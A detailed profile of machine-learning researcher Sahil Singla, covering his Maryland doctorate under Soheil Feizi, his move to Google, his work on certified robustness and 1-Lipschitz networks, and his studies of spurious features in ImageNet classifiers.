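# Sahil Singla: from Soheil Feizi's University of Maryland lab to Google

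## Education, doctorate and the move to Google

Sahil Singla is a research scientist at Google who works on machine learning. He did his PhD at the University of Maryland, College Park, from August 2018 to December 2022, advised by the computer scientist Soheil Feizi. Most of his published work concerns image classifiers, programs that label what a photograph shows, and he has studied two ways they go wrong.

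An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is too small for a person to notice but makes a model give a wrong answer. For example, an attacker can start with a photograph that the model labels correctly, work out which changes to the pixel values would most increase the model's error, and shift the pixels slightly in that direction so that the model returns a different label.

Classifiers also fail when no attacker is present. A classifier trained on labelled photographs can learn to use anything in them that predicts the label. On his home page, Singla distinguishes core features, which are part of the object, from spurious features, which often appear with the object but are not part of it. In his example, fingers are a spurious feature for the class "band aid". A model that relies on fingers will do well on test photographs that resemble its training photographs, but may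 miss a band aid lying on a table.

Researchers can judge a defence against perturbations by running known attacks and counting how often the model still answers correctly, but a better attack may later lower that figure. They can instead supply a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a stated size, including any that nobody has thought of yet, can alter the model's answer on a given input. Papers on certificates report two numbers. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a certificate of the stated size holds.

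A certificate's weakness is that it depends on how someone defines the "size" of a change. Singla's certificates treat each image as a long list of numbers and use straight-line distance. This does not match human vision, because an image can move a long way by that measure and still look much the same to a person. Cassidy Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi addressed this problem in a 2021 paper, which Singla summarises on his home page. They observed that models that resist one kind of change are still fragile against other kinds. So they used a neural network as a stand-in for human perception and trained a classifier against an approximation of all the changes that a person would not notice. They then tested it against five attacks that they had not used in training. Against the five taken together, it was more than twice as accurate as the next best model. This defence covers a wide range of changes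 but comes without a proof. Singla spent more of his doctorate on proofs that cover a narrower set of changes.

Nearly all of this work relies on a few standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, and the usual ImageNet benchmark contains larger photographs in 1,000. ImageNet came out in 2010 and became the default test for new classifiers; according to the NeurIPS page *ImageNet*, models are now close to "solving" it. Singla reports his certified guarantees mainly on the tiny CIFAR images and his studies of spurious features on ImageNet's much larger photographs.

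### From Delhi to Maryland

According to his CV, Singla studied for a Bachelor of Technology in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi from August 2010 to July 2014. He had ranked 47th in India among about half a million candidates in the 2010 IIT entrance examination.

He then spent four years in industry. He worked for a year as an analyst at Goldman Sachs in Bangalore, where he helped speed up option pricing, and then cofounded WaltonPay, a startup that assessed creditworthiness from text messages. At Farmguide he wrote software that traced farm boundaries in satellite images, and at APUS he got neural style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, to run on phones. He was a quantitative analyst at Quadeye Securities for most of the months in 2018 before he started his doctorate. He also lists consulting work on farm imagery from August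 2017 to December 2018, which overlaps with both Quadeye and his first term at Maryland.

Singla joined Feizi's group in August 2018, and their first paper together appeared in 2019. Feizi had finished his PhD at MIT in 2016 and held a postdoctoral post at Stanford before he came to Maryland, where he is now an associate professor. The University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi* page lists his field as reliable and trustworthy AI.

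Singla lists two awards from these years. The computer science department gave him a Dean's Fellowship, worth $2,500, which he says goes to only two students in their first and second years. The Graduate School gave him its Outstanding Research Assistant Award, for the top 2% of graduate research assistants in a year.

His only research internship was at Microsoft Research from June to August 2020, where he worked with Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar, Shital Shah and Eric Horvitz. It seems to have influenced his research a good deal. His earlier papers had dealt with certificates and with methods for explaining a model's individual answers. The internship led to *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), his first paper on finding groups of images on which a classifier does badly, and he worked on that problem for the rest of his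 doctorate. He spoke about both lines of work at Microsoft that summer, to one group about provable defences on 22 July and to another about extracting visual features for error analysis on 14 August.

He presented his thesis proposal to Feizi, David Jacobs and Tom Goldstein on 22 November 2021, and defended his dissertation on 14 December 2022. The notice of the defence, *PhD Defense* (2022), lists six committee members: Feizi, Behtash Babadi as the dean's representative, Goldstein, Ming Lin, René Vidal of Johns Hopkins University, and Horvitz. Horvitz had collaborated with Singla during the internship, and Singla names him as a referee in his CV. Apart from Feizi and Horvitz, no one on the committee had published with Singla. He started at Google in Mountain View, California, in January 2023.

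### The dissertation

Deep learning models do very well on benchmarks, sometimes better than people, but much worse on data that differ from their training data. In his dissertation, *Reliable Deep Learning: a Robustness Perspective* (2022), Singla gives spurious features as a key reason for this and treats the weakness to adversarial perturbations as a related limitation. He argues that the work matters because these flaws "can potentially create life-threatening situations" when people deploy such models in safety-critical applications. He had made a milder version of the point a year earlier, in the abstract of his paper on Salient ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that marks core and spurious features. The argument is plausible, but it goes further than his own evidence. In the papers behind the dissertation, he and his coauthors report results on standard image collections, and their abstracts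 mention no trial on a deployed safety-critical system.

The dissertation begins with the defence against unforeseen attacks that Singla built with Laidlaw and Feizi. It then turns to the curvature of the loss, which he studied in three separate problems. The loss measures how wrong a model's answer is. Its slope is how fast the loss changes as the input changes, and its curvature is how fast the slope changes.

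Singla studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer. The usual methods for drawing these maps use the slope and ignore the curvature. With Eric Wallace, Shi Feng and Feizi, Singla proved that adding the curvature barely changes the map when a classifier has many classes to choose from and is confident in its answer. They then checked this on ImageNet classifiers.

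Sahil Singla also studied overfitting in adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on images perturbed to fool it so that it learns to resist such attacks. The model often resists attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new ones. Vasu Singla, Sahil Singla, Feizi and Jacobs traced much of this gap to the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Functions with low curvature narrowed the gap considerably. Sahil Singla also used curvature to compute robustness certificates.

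The next part covers building blocks for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output changes by no more than their input does, measured in straight-line distance. This property allows certificates to be computed with little computing power. The last part deals with failures on ordinary images. Singla used the neurons of an adversarially trained model as detectors of visual patterns and looked for patterns whose presence or absence was associated with a high error rate. To repair a failure, he searched the web for pictures resembling the ones the model got wrong and added them to the training set.

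A year earlier, Singla had planned a smaller thesis. The abstract of his thesis proposal, *PhD Proposal* (2021), lists three pieces of work: certificates and attacks based on curvature, an orthogonal convolution layer for 1-Lipschitz networks, and a framework for discovering spurious features. His attempt to repair failures as well as find them came in his final year and is not in that abstract.

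### Coauthors and public statements

The computer science bibliography dblp lists 14 conference papers under *Sahil Singla 0002*, its entry for the Maryland researcher. Feizi co-wrote 13 of them, all except the paper from the Microsoft internship. Singla is first author of nine, and Singla and Feizi wrote five of those by themselves.

Singla and Feizi wrote the main papers on certificates and 1-Lipschitz networks by themselves, except for one with Surbhi Singla. More people joined the work on spurious features, most notably Mazda Moayeri, Singla's most frequent student coauthor. Moayeri coauthored three of the conference papers, all on spurious features or repairing failures, and led two of them. Laidlaw, Vasu Singla and Vedant Nanda led the remaining papers on which Sahil Singla was not first author, and Nanda's was on fairness.

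Two of the 14 papers appeared at conferences after Singla had left for Google, one at NeurIPS in 2023 and one at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2024. Both had come out as preprints in 2022, so they belong to the doctorate.

Singla has no known talk, post or interview on AI safety or governance in general. His CV lists four invited talks, all technical. He gave two of them outside Microsoft, in June 2021 for a Stanford centre on AI in medical imaging and in February 2022 for the London Machine Learning Meetup, and both were on the same subjects as his papers. His paper with Nanda comes closest to a policy argument. Nanda, Singla and their coauthors found that perturbations fool classifiers more easily on some subgroups than on others, in some cases subgroups defined by race or gender, and argued that audits of deployed systems should check for this. Feizi, however, writes on his own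 site, in *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, that in 2024 he testified on AI safety and reliability before a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives.

### How far the sources can be trusted

Singla's doctorate is well documented. The department announced his proposal and defence on dated pages, dblp lists the same 14 papers as his CV, and a note on the first page of the Microsoft paper confirms the internship. The dissertation has two dates because it was issued in 2022 and entered the university's repository on 23 June 2023. The CV is the only source for his four years in industry and for his statement that the Indian government uses the farm-boundary software.

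His home page is undated, and on it he calls himself both a fourth-year PhD student and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The student line must date from about 2021, since the proposal notice has him in his fourth year that November. He left it in when he later updated the page, whose news items include two papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, by which time he was in his fifth year. The page also gives the wrong abstract for his 2020 paper on provable defences. The abstract shown is from an unrelated paper about distances between probability distributions, so the 2020 paper itself is the better source for what it contains.

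The name of his employer also differs between his CV, which gives Google Research, and his home page, which gives Google DeepMind. On the home page he says he works on "diffusion models, RLHF and thinking LLMs". Diffusion models generate images. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its output, and a "thinking" language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He may have moved between the two units, or one of the pages may be out of date. The CV dates from 2023 or later, since it includes papers accepted for NeurIPS 2023 and WACV 2024.

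Readers can also confuse him with another Sahil Singla, an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who designs algorithms for problems with uncertain inputs. Both studied at IIT Delhi, where the professor received his B.Tech in 2011, a year after the Google researcher arrived. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Sahil Singla* page lists the professor's master's from Waterloo in 2013 and PhD from Carnegie Mellon in 2018. Georgia Tech's *Sahil Singla* page also lists learning theory among his research areas, so a search for the name together with "machine learning" can easily return either man. Readers can distinguish them by their doctorates, since the Google researcher received his from Maryland in 2022.

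The latest dated evidence of where Singla works now is indirect. The bibliography dblp has a separate entry, *Sahil Singla 0005*, for a Sahil Singla at Google Research. Its staff last updated the entry on 18 February 2026 and do not link it to the Maryland graduate. The newest paper listed there is from 2025. He is very probably the same man, but an updated index page is weak evidence of a current job, and no statement from Singla himself dated 2026 has been found.

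## Research that proves a classifier withstands small changes

Singla's first proof at Maryland concerned explanations of a model's answers. It dealt with curvature, which he soon put to use in certificates.

### From saliency maps to certificates

The usual saliency map uses only the slope of the loss. To see what curvature adds, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, approximated the loss after a small change Δ to the image as

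loss at the image + slope · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H, the Hessian, lists the curvature for every pair of pixel values. They then looked for the Δ that raises this quantity most, with a penalty on large changes, and drew the map from it.

For an ImageNet photograph, H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, is too large to store. But many networks are piecewise linear, so near any one image their class scores are a linear function of the pixels. Then H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ, where W holds the slopes of the class scores and p holds the model's class probabilities. With this formula, the team needed about four seconds per image to compute the directions in which the loss bends.

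When the model gives nearly all the probability to one class and splits the rest evenly among the others, the middle factor, diag(p) − ppᵀ, has about c times as much curvature in one direction as in any other, where c is the number of classes. As c grows, H comes close to a matrix with curvature in only one direction, which is parallel to the slope. Adding the curvature therefore changes the length of the best Δ but barely changes its direction, so the map looks the same.

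The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many classes. To see whether 1,000 classes were enough, the team compared the two maps on 1,000 random ImageNet images. The maps were nearly the same when the classifier was confident, but differed considerably when it was not. The team conjectured that the curved version is more faithful when the classifier is not confident.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, computed certificates using the curvature of f, the right class's score minus a rival's, rather than the curvature of the loss. The goal is to find the distance from an image x₀ to the nearest point where f falls to zero and the answer flips. This distance is hard to compute exactly because f bends in complicated ways, and a search can settle on a point that is not the nearest.

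They solved an easier problem, minimising ½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x) over x for a chosen number η. For any η, the minimum is at most half the squared distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes, so it provides the lower bound a certificate needs. The distance term has a curvature of exactly 1 in every direction. If the curvature of f always lies between a negative number m and a positive number M, any η from −1/M to −1/m therefore keeps the sum bowl-shaped, and simple descent can find its minimum. When the largest of these minima occurs at a point where f is zero, the bound is exact and that point is the closest adversarial example. This happened in 44.17% of cases with a two-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in 19.53% with four layers.

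Large values of m and M make the certificate useless, so Singla and Feizi derived a computable bound on them and penalised it during training. On MNIST, their method reached certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% for networks of two, three and four layers. Interval bound propagation, a rival method that tracks the range of values each neuron could take, reached 44.96%, 44.74% and 44.66%. The lead shrank from about 25 points at two layers to under 9 at four, which is a concern for a method meant to protect deep networks.

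### How far a convolution layer can stretch a signal

Certifying a deep network requires knowing how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. Image classifiers mostly use convolution layers, which slide a small filter across the picture. Each of these layers is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix, and the most it can magnify a change is that matrix's largest singular value. This value is hard to compute directly because the matrix is so large. For a typical first layer on an ImageNet photograph, it has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns.

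*Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019; published at a conference in 2021) bounds a convolution layer's stretch, the most it can magnify a change in its input, without building the layer's full matrix. The method rearranges the numbers in an h-by-w filter into four much smaller matrices, computes the stretch of each, and multiplies the smallest stretch by √(hw). Singla and Feizi proved that the result is never below the layer's true stretch. Engineers had already been using the stretch of one of the four matrices as a rule of thumb with no guarantee, and multiplying it by √(hw) makes it a valid upper bound.

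On a trained 18-layer network, the bound was between 1.02 and 1.55 times the true value in every layer except the first, where it was 1.8 times. Computing the bound took about 0.03 seconds for most layers, while one exact method took up to 15.8 seconds. Another method was about as fast as the bound on the early layers but took one second on the largest.

However, the stretching multiplies from layer to layer. If each of 40 layers can stretch a signal by a factor of 2.1, the bound for the whole network is about 7.7 trillion, and calculating a certificate requires dividing by that number. A deep network can only have a useful certificate if its layers barely stretch the signal.

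### Skew Orthogonal Convolutions

Layers that shrink signals cause a different problem, which Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse identified in 2018. Training sends an error signal backwards through the network, and each shrinking layer weakens it until the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Orthogonal layers fix this by preserving the length of every signal, as a rotation does.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, built such layers from a textbook fact. A matrix A is skew-symmetric if swapping its rows and columns flips the sign of every entry, and the exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. The exponential is the series

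exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. Take the 2-by-2 matrix A with rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0). Squaring it gives −θ² times the identity, so the even terms of the series add up to cos θ and the odd ones to sin θ. The result has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), which is a rotation by the angle θ. Training can set θ to anything and the layer still preserves length.

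For a convolution, the construction has four steps.

1. Start with any filter M and subtract a flipped copy of it. With a single channel, the flip reverses the filter both left to right and top to bottom. Singla and Feizi proved that this always gives a skew-symmetric filter L, and that every skew-symmetric filter arises in this way.
2. Divide L by the smallest of the four numbers from *Fantastic Four*, then multiply by 0.7. For a 3-by-3 filter this keeps the stretch of L at or below 2.1.
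3. Apply the exponential without ever writing out the large matrix. The layer takes the image, adds the filtered image, adds half of the twice-filtered image, and so on through the series.
4. Stop after k terms. If L stretches signals by at most s, the error is at most sᵏ/k!.

In the 2-by-2 example with θ = 1, stopping the series after four terms gives 0.5 and 0.833, where the true cosine and sine are 0.540 and 0.841. A signal of length 1 comes out with length 0.972. The error is 0.0411, within the bound of 1/4! ≈ 0.0417. Because the bound divides by a factorial, the error soon becomes negligible as terms are added. Singla and Feizi used six terms in training, for speed, and twelve in testing. The measured stretch of L stayed below 1.8 in testing, so the error there was at most 1.8¹²/12!, or about 0.0000024.

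They compared their layer with BCOP, an earlier orthogonal convolution, in otherwise identical networks on CIFAR-10. The two performed similarly with five layers. With 40 layers, Singla's version had a standard accuracy (on unaltered images) of 71.63% and a certified accuracy of 54.36%, compared with 60.17% and 38.87% for BCOP, and it trained in about half the time. It was slower to run after training because it has to filter each new image repeatedly. Both had much lower standard accuracy than an ordinary 18-layer network, which scored 95.10% but provided no certificate.

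### A certificate worked through

Suppose a classifier's scores together form a 1-Lipschitz map, so changing an image by a distance d changes the list of scores by at most d. Suppose also that for some image the top score exceeds the runner-up by 0.5. The gap closes fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by d/√2 each, which narrows the gap by √2 × d. The classifier's answer therefore cannot change until d reaches 0.5/√2, or about 0.354.

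The common test radius is 36/255, about 0.141, so this image passes easily. Any correct answer with a gap of at least 0.2 would pass. The calculation takes one run of the network and some arithmetic, and the guarantee is deterministic. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative for large networks, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

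### Raising the scores

Singla published two further papers in 2022, both trying to recover the accuracy that 1-Lipschitz networks lose. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021), the preprint of the earlier paper, starts with the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. Each class has its own row of weights in that layer, and an orthogonal layer keeps every row at right angles to the others. With 100 classes, adjusting one row means adjusting the other 99, so training the network on one class disturbs how it scores the rest.

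They let the rows point in any direction, provided each had length 1, and changed the certificate to divide the gap between two scores by the distance between their two rows. For rows at right angles, that distance is √2, which gives the old formula. In a 15-layer network on CIFAR-100, standard accuracy rose from 42.92% to 47.72% and certified accuracy from 28.81% to 33.52%. The change made little difference on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

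The same paper introduced Householder activations. Most 1-Lipschitz networks used an activation called MaxMin, which takes two numbers and puts the larger first. This is the same as treating the numbers as a point and reflecting it across the diagonal line when the second number is larger. A Householder activation lets the network learn the angle of that line. Singla and his coauthors also proved that a piecewise linear activation that preserves the length of the error signal can switch between two rules without a jump only if the rules differ by a reflection. They added a training term that rewards larger certificates on correctly classified images, which helped most at larger radii.

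In *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, Singla and Feizi (2022) reused the curvature certificate of 2020, which had worked best on shallow networks. They replaced the classifier's last layer with a small network that has one hidden layer, and applied the certificate only to that network. Everything before it is 1-Lipschitz, so if the small network's answer does not change within some distance of its input, the whole classifier's answer does not change within the same distance of the image.

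They also designed pooling layers, which shrink the picture as it passes through the network. These layers use the distance from a point to a given curve, which the network can learn. This distance is a 1-Lipschitz function, meaning it never changes by more than the point moves. A faster way of computing the weight updates cut training time by 32% in the deepest network. Because small errors in many layers could raise the network's overall stretch above 1, they used 15 terms of the series in testing and divided each certificate by the measured stretch.

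Their highest standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.57% and their highest certified accuracy was 67.13%, but these came from different networks. The same is true of the CIFAR-100 figures, 51.84% and 39.27%. The table below pairs standard and certified scores from the same network.

### Later 1-Lipschitz networks

These scores were records in 2022, but later networks have beaten them. BRONet, the network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), did it with a different orthogonal layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) then beat BRONet with a design that has no convolutions and mixes neighbouring parts of the picture by shifting them. All certified scores in the table are for a radius of 36/255, with no extra training images.

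| Network | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 standard | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi, 2021, 20 layers | 76.43% | 61.92% | 43.07% | 29.18% |
| Singla and colleagues, 2021 preprint, 20 layers | 76.34% | 62.63% | 47.84% | 34.77% |
| Singla and Feizi, 2022, 10 layers (CIFAR-10) and 25 layers (CIFAR-100) | 79.57% | 66.75% | 51.59% | 39.27% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 54.3% | 40.2% |
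| LipNeXt, 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |

With synthetic training images from a diffusion model, a larger LipNeXt reached 92.7% and 81.7% on CIFAR-10, and 63.6% and 55.2% on CIFAR-100.

Researchers still compare new work with Singla's layers, though not always with his best results. Hu and colleagues list them at 62.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which matches the 2021 preprint but leaves out the better scores of 2022. This makes LipNeXt's lead look like nearly 11 points when it is about 6. Hu and colleagues also reprint a fairer test, which puts several kinds of layer into newer networks trained with the synthetic images. In that test, Singla's layers reach 78.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and BRONet's reach 78.3%. The choice of orthogonal layer therefore seems to explain little of the progress since 2022, and better network designs, training methods and data probably explain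 more.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) include Singla's Skew Orthogonal Convolutions among the established constructions in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this research. They note that the method's main drawback is recomputing the series for every input. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) shows how to compute the exponential of the filter once and reuse it, and *Orthogonium* (2026), which describes a software library of such layers, includes the same method. The gain is limited in practice because the combined filter is larger and standard software runs small filters fastest. *LipSSD* (2026), which extends 1-Lipschitz networks to locating objects in pictures, uses other orthogonal convolutions instead of Singla's.

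The idea behind the layer has lasted better than the layer itself. LipNeXt also uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, but applies it to each training update instead of to the layer. Because the updates are small, a few terms of the series are enough, which made it possible to train models with up to two billion parameters.

### What the certificates cover

The distances are very small. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and a change of size 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. An attacker could instead put the whole change into one colour value of one pixel, shifting it by 36 levels. At three times that radius, 108/255, the LipNeXt network in the table certifies only 43.3% of CIFAR-10 images.

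LipNeXt has extended the approach from Singla's tiny test images to ImageNet, where its certified accuracy is 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. That radius is a far stricter test on CIFAR, because small images spread the same total change over far fewer pixels. For ImageNet photographs at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 is closer to the CIFAR test, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius is 22.4%. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the design behind language models, that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The standard attention layers in transformers have no fixed limit on how much they can amplify a change in their input.

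A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable. If a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every nearby image. A certified answer can be right for a bad reason too. A classifier that recognises band aids by the fingers beside them could receive a large certificate on every such photograph, because erasing the fingers changes the picture far more than any certified radius allows.

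## Experiments that find where image classifiers fail

To find out which visual patterns classifiers rely on, Singla and his coauthors ran experiments on trained models and often asked people to judge what the models had learned.

### Groups of photographs with high error

A classifier with good overall accuracy can still do badly on certain kinds of photographs. To find these kinds, researchers normally pay people to label every image with attributes such as the weather or the background. This is expensive, and people may not think of the attributes that affect the model's accuracy. In the paper from his Microsoft internship, Singla and colleagues took the attributes from a second neural network instead.

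That network was a robust model, meaning one trained adversarially. Many neurons in its next-to-last layer respond to patterns that people can recognise, such as a buckle or a dog's collar, whereas an ordinary model's neurons are usually much harder to interpret. The activation of one such neuron is called a neural feature. The robust model is used only to describe the photographs, so the classifier under study can be of any kind.

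To work out what a neuron detects, a person looks at the photographs that activate it most, along with heatmaps of the regions responsible. If these are ambiguous, the person can also look at copies of the photographs that a program has altered to activate the neuron even more. In one case, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body, tail or face, depending on the photograph. The altered copies exaggerated the limbs and tail, which suggested that the neuron detects those.

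The method, named Barlow, takes all the photographs of one class and selects the 20 neural features most informative about whether the classifier gets a photograph wrong. It then uses them to train a small decision tree to predict the errors. Each path through the tree is a simple rule that picks out a group of photographs.

For example, a standard 50-layer classifier got 30.85% of ImageNet's purse photographs wrong. In the group where the neuron for buckles had an activation below 0.3641, the error rate was 41.79%, and this group contained 64% of all the errors on purses. These figures imply that the group held about 47% of the purse photographs and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%, roughly half as high.

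A buckle is part of a purse, so this is a core feature that the classifier relies on too heavily. Barlow also found spurious features, such as dog collars. When the classifier predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.93% of the time overall, but 31.84% of the time when the neuron for dog collars was weak. The team acknowledged that rules like these only show a correlation. Purses photographed without a visible buckle may differ in other ways that make them hard to recognise.

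The team tested whether people could understand the features by showing 1,200 of them to 312 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers rated how easy each feature was to describe and how confident they were, and both averages were above 3 out of 5 for more than 800 features. These pictures seemed clear to the workers, but the workers may still have misread some of the neurons.

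In a second test, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each used Barlow to examine two sets of photographs. Ten could describe the features for both sets, and the other four could for only one. Some of the four had trouble because a single neuron responded to two things, such as sky and wires, which makes a rule based on that neuron hard to act on.

### Salient ImageNet

Barlow relies on a classifier's mistakes, so it can miss a spurious feature that usually leads to the right answer. For *Salient ImageNet*, first posted as *Causal ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore chose neurons without looking at errors. For each class, they calculated each neuron's average contribution to the class score by multiplying its average activation by the weight that connects it to that score. They kept the five neurons with the largest contributions.

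Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each neuron from the five photographs that activated it most, together with heatmaps and altered copies. They said whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The neuron counted as core for that class if most chose the main object, and as spurious otherwise. The same neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another. A neuron that detects flowers, for instance, is core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies.

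The study covered 232 classes and five neurons for each, or 1,160 class-neuron pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five neurons were spurious.

Singla and Feizi then extended each label from five photographs to the 65 in the class that most activated the neuron, and used the heatmaps to mark the regions. This produced a collection of 52,521 images. To check the extended labels, they showed workers the five images of the 65 that activated the neuron most and the five that activated it least, for every spurious feature. In 152 of 160 cases (95%), most workers said that both sets of heatmaps highlighted the same thing.

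The marked regions can be used to test any ImageNet classifier. Singla and Feizi added random noise to one kind of region at a time, keeping the content visible, and measured how much accuracy fell. A standard classifier was 95.4% accurate on photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

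Drakes were an extreme case. Across all classes, four standard classifiers lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious regions, at every noise level. Singla and Feizi concluded that the models do not distinguish between the two kinds of region, but their comparison had a flaw that Singla helped correct a few months later. They had measured the two losses on different photographs, because each measurement used only images with a marked region of the relevant kind. The core and spurious regions could also overlap.

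### From 232 classes to all of ImageNet

The next paper, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), on which Singla and Mazda Moayeri shared the lead, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, has more than a million marked regions. The paper reported 630 spurious pairs of a class and a neuron, in 357 classes. The extended labels were less reliable for spurious features, where workers confirmed 86.83% of them, than for core features, where workers confirmed 96.48%.

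To correct the earlier test, they used the same photographs for both measurements and treated everything outside the enlarged core region as spurious. They then scored 42 models on how much more each depended on the object than on its surroundings, with 1 as the highest possible score. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, so the transformers relied more on the surroundings.

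They also used the marked regions in training, adding noise outside the core region of some images and penalising the model when its loss was sensitive to pixels there. Accuracy on images with this noise rose from 52.02% to 63.86%, and standard accuracy did not fall.

For 15 classes, all five neurons were spurious, so there were no core regions to mark. Moayeri led a paper on these classes, *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022). The team had workers outline the objects by hand, then covered each object with grey or with a piece of the background. One transformer still named the missing object more than half the time. Guessing cannot explain this, because the model was choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The objects in these classes tend to be small and off-centre, which may be why models learn the surroundings instead.

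Noise and grey patches both create images unlike anything a classifier saw in training, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the strangeness of the image. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Spuriosity Rankings* by sorting the unaltered photographs in each class according to how strongly they activated the spurious neurons. For otters, the top-ranked photographs show animals in water and the bottom-ranked ones show animals on land. All 89 models they tested did 10 to 30 points worse on the bottom-ranked photographs.

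The models also tended to do poorly on the same classes. The average correlation between two models' gaps across classes was 0.69, which suggests that the training photographs matter more than the model's design. But in about 16% of the classes, accuracy was higher without the spurious feature. Models did 54.2 points worse on photographs of car wheels that showed much of the car, probably because they classified the photograph as a car instead. Many such photographs contain two objects that ImageNet has classes for, so part of the measured error comes from the labels.

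### Repairing the failures

Moayeri and his coauthors also used the rankings to repair five models. They retrained only the last layer of each, using the 100 photographs with the weakest spurious features from each affected class's training set. This brought the accuracy gap below 5 points and lowered standard accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

Singla led a different approach, which adds new photographs to the training set. In *Data-Centric Debugging* (2022), Singla, Chegini and colleagues chose 160 classes on which 20 accurate models did poorly and collected about 950,000 photographs of them from Flickr searches. Many did not show the object searched for, and adding all of them lowered accuracy on the original ImageNet test for these classes by nearly 14 points. The team instead took some of the photographs that a classifier had misclassified and added only the Flickr images that most resembled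 them.

They tested the retrained classifier on 719 other photographs that the original had misclassified, and it got 213 (29.62%) right. The original scored zero on this set by construction, so almost any retraining would look like an improvement. A classifier retrained on randomly chosen Flickr images of the same classes is a fairer comparison, and it got 145 (20.17%) right. Choosing similar images therefore fixed 68 more failures than choosing random ones, but about 70% of the 719 remained.

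### Criticism of neuron-based labelling

The main outside criticism comes from Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) at the University of Tübingen. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, they argue that a spurious feature is harmful when it makes a classifier predict an object that is not there. For example, photographs of hummingbirds often include a feeder, and classifiers label a feeder as "hummingbird" even when there is no bird or when bees are on it. They also point out that adding noise to the marked regions did not distinguish core from spurious features in Salient ImageNet, so it is unclear how many of Singla's features are harmful in this sense.

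They also found that the five neurons with the largest contributions are often redundant. For hummingbirds, these neurons miss the feeder, although it is clearly visible in about 15% of the training photographs. The Tübingen group instead looked for combinations of neurons that vary together within a class, which separates the patterns better. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes, about half of Singla and Moayeri's 630. For their main examples, they confirmed the harm by collecting web photographs that show the feature without the object.

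*Spuriosity Rankings*, posted the same month, partly answers the question of harm by showing that classifiers do worse on real photographs when the labelled features are missing. It does not test whether those features alone trigger a wrong answer, which is the kind of harm that concerns Neuhaus and his coauthors. Moayeri's test is better than theirs for predicting missed objects but worse for predicting false alarms.

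A robust model used as the detector might exaggerate the importance of some background features, because adversarial training changes what a model learns. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) found that robust versions of a common convolutional network use backgrounds more than ordinary versions do. The results from 89 models make this less worrying, since ordinary models were sensitive to the same features.

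Those results cannot reveal features that other models use but the robust model never learned. Of the features it did learn, workers saw only five neurons per class. In the first Salient ImageNet study, spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so there are probably more below fifth place. Singla and Feizi also warned that heatmaps may not help with features that have no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. Finding no spurious feature for a class is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

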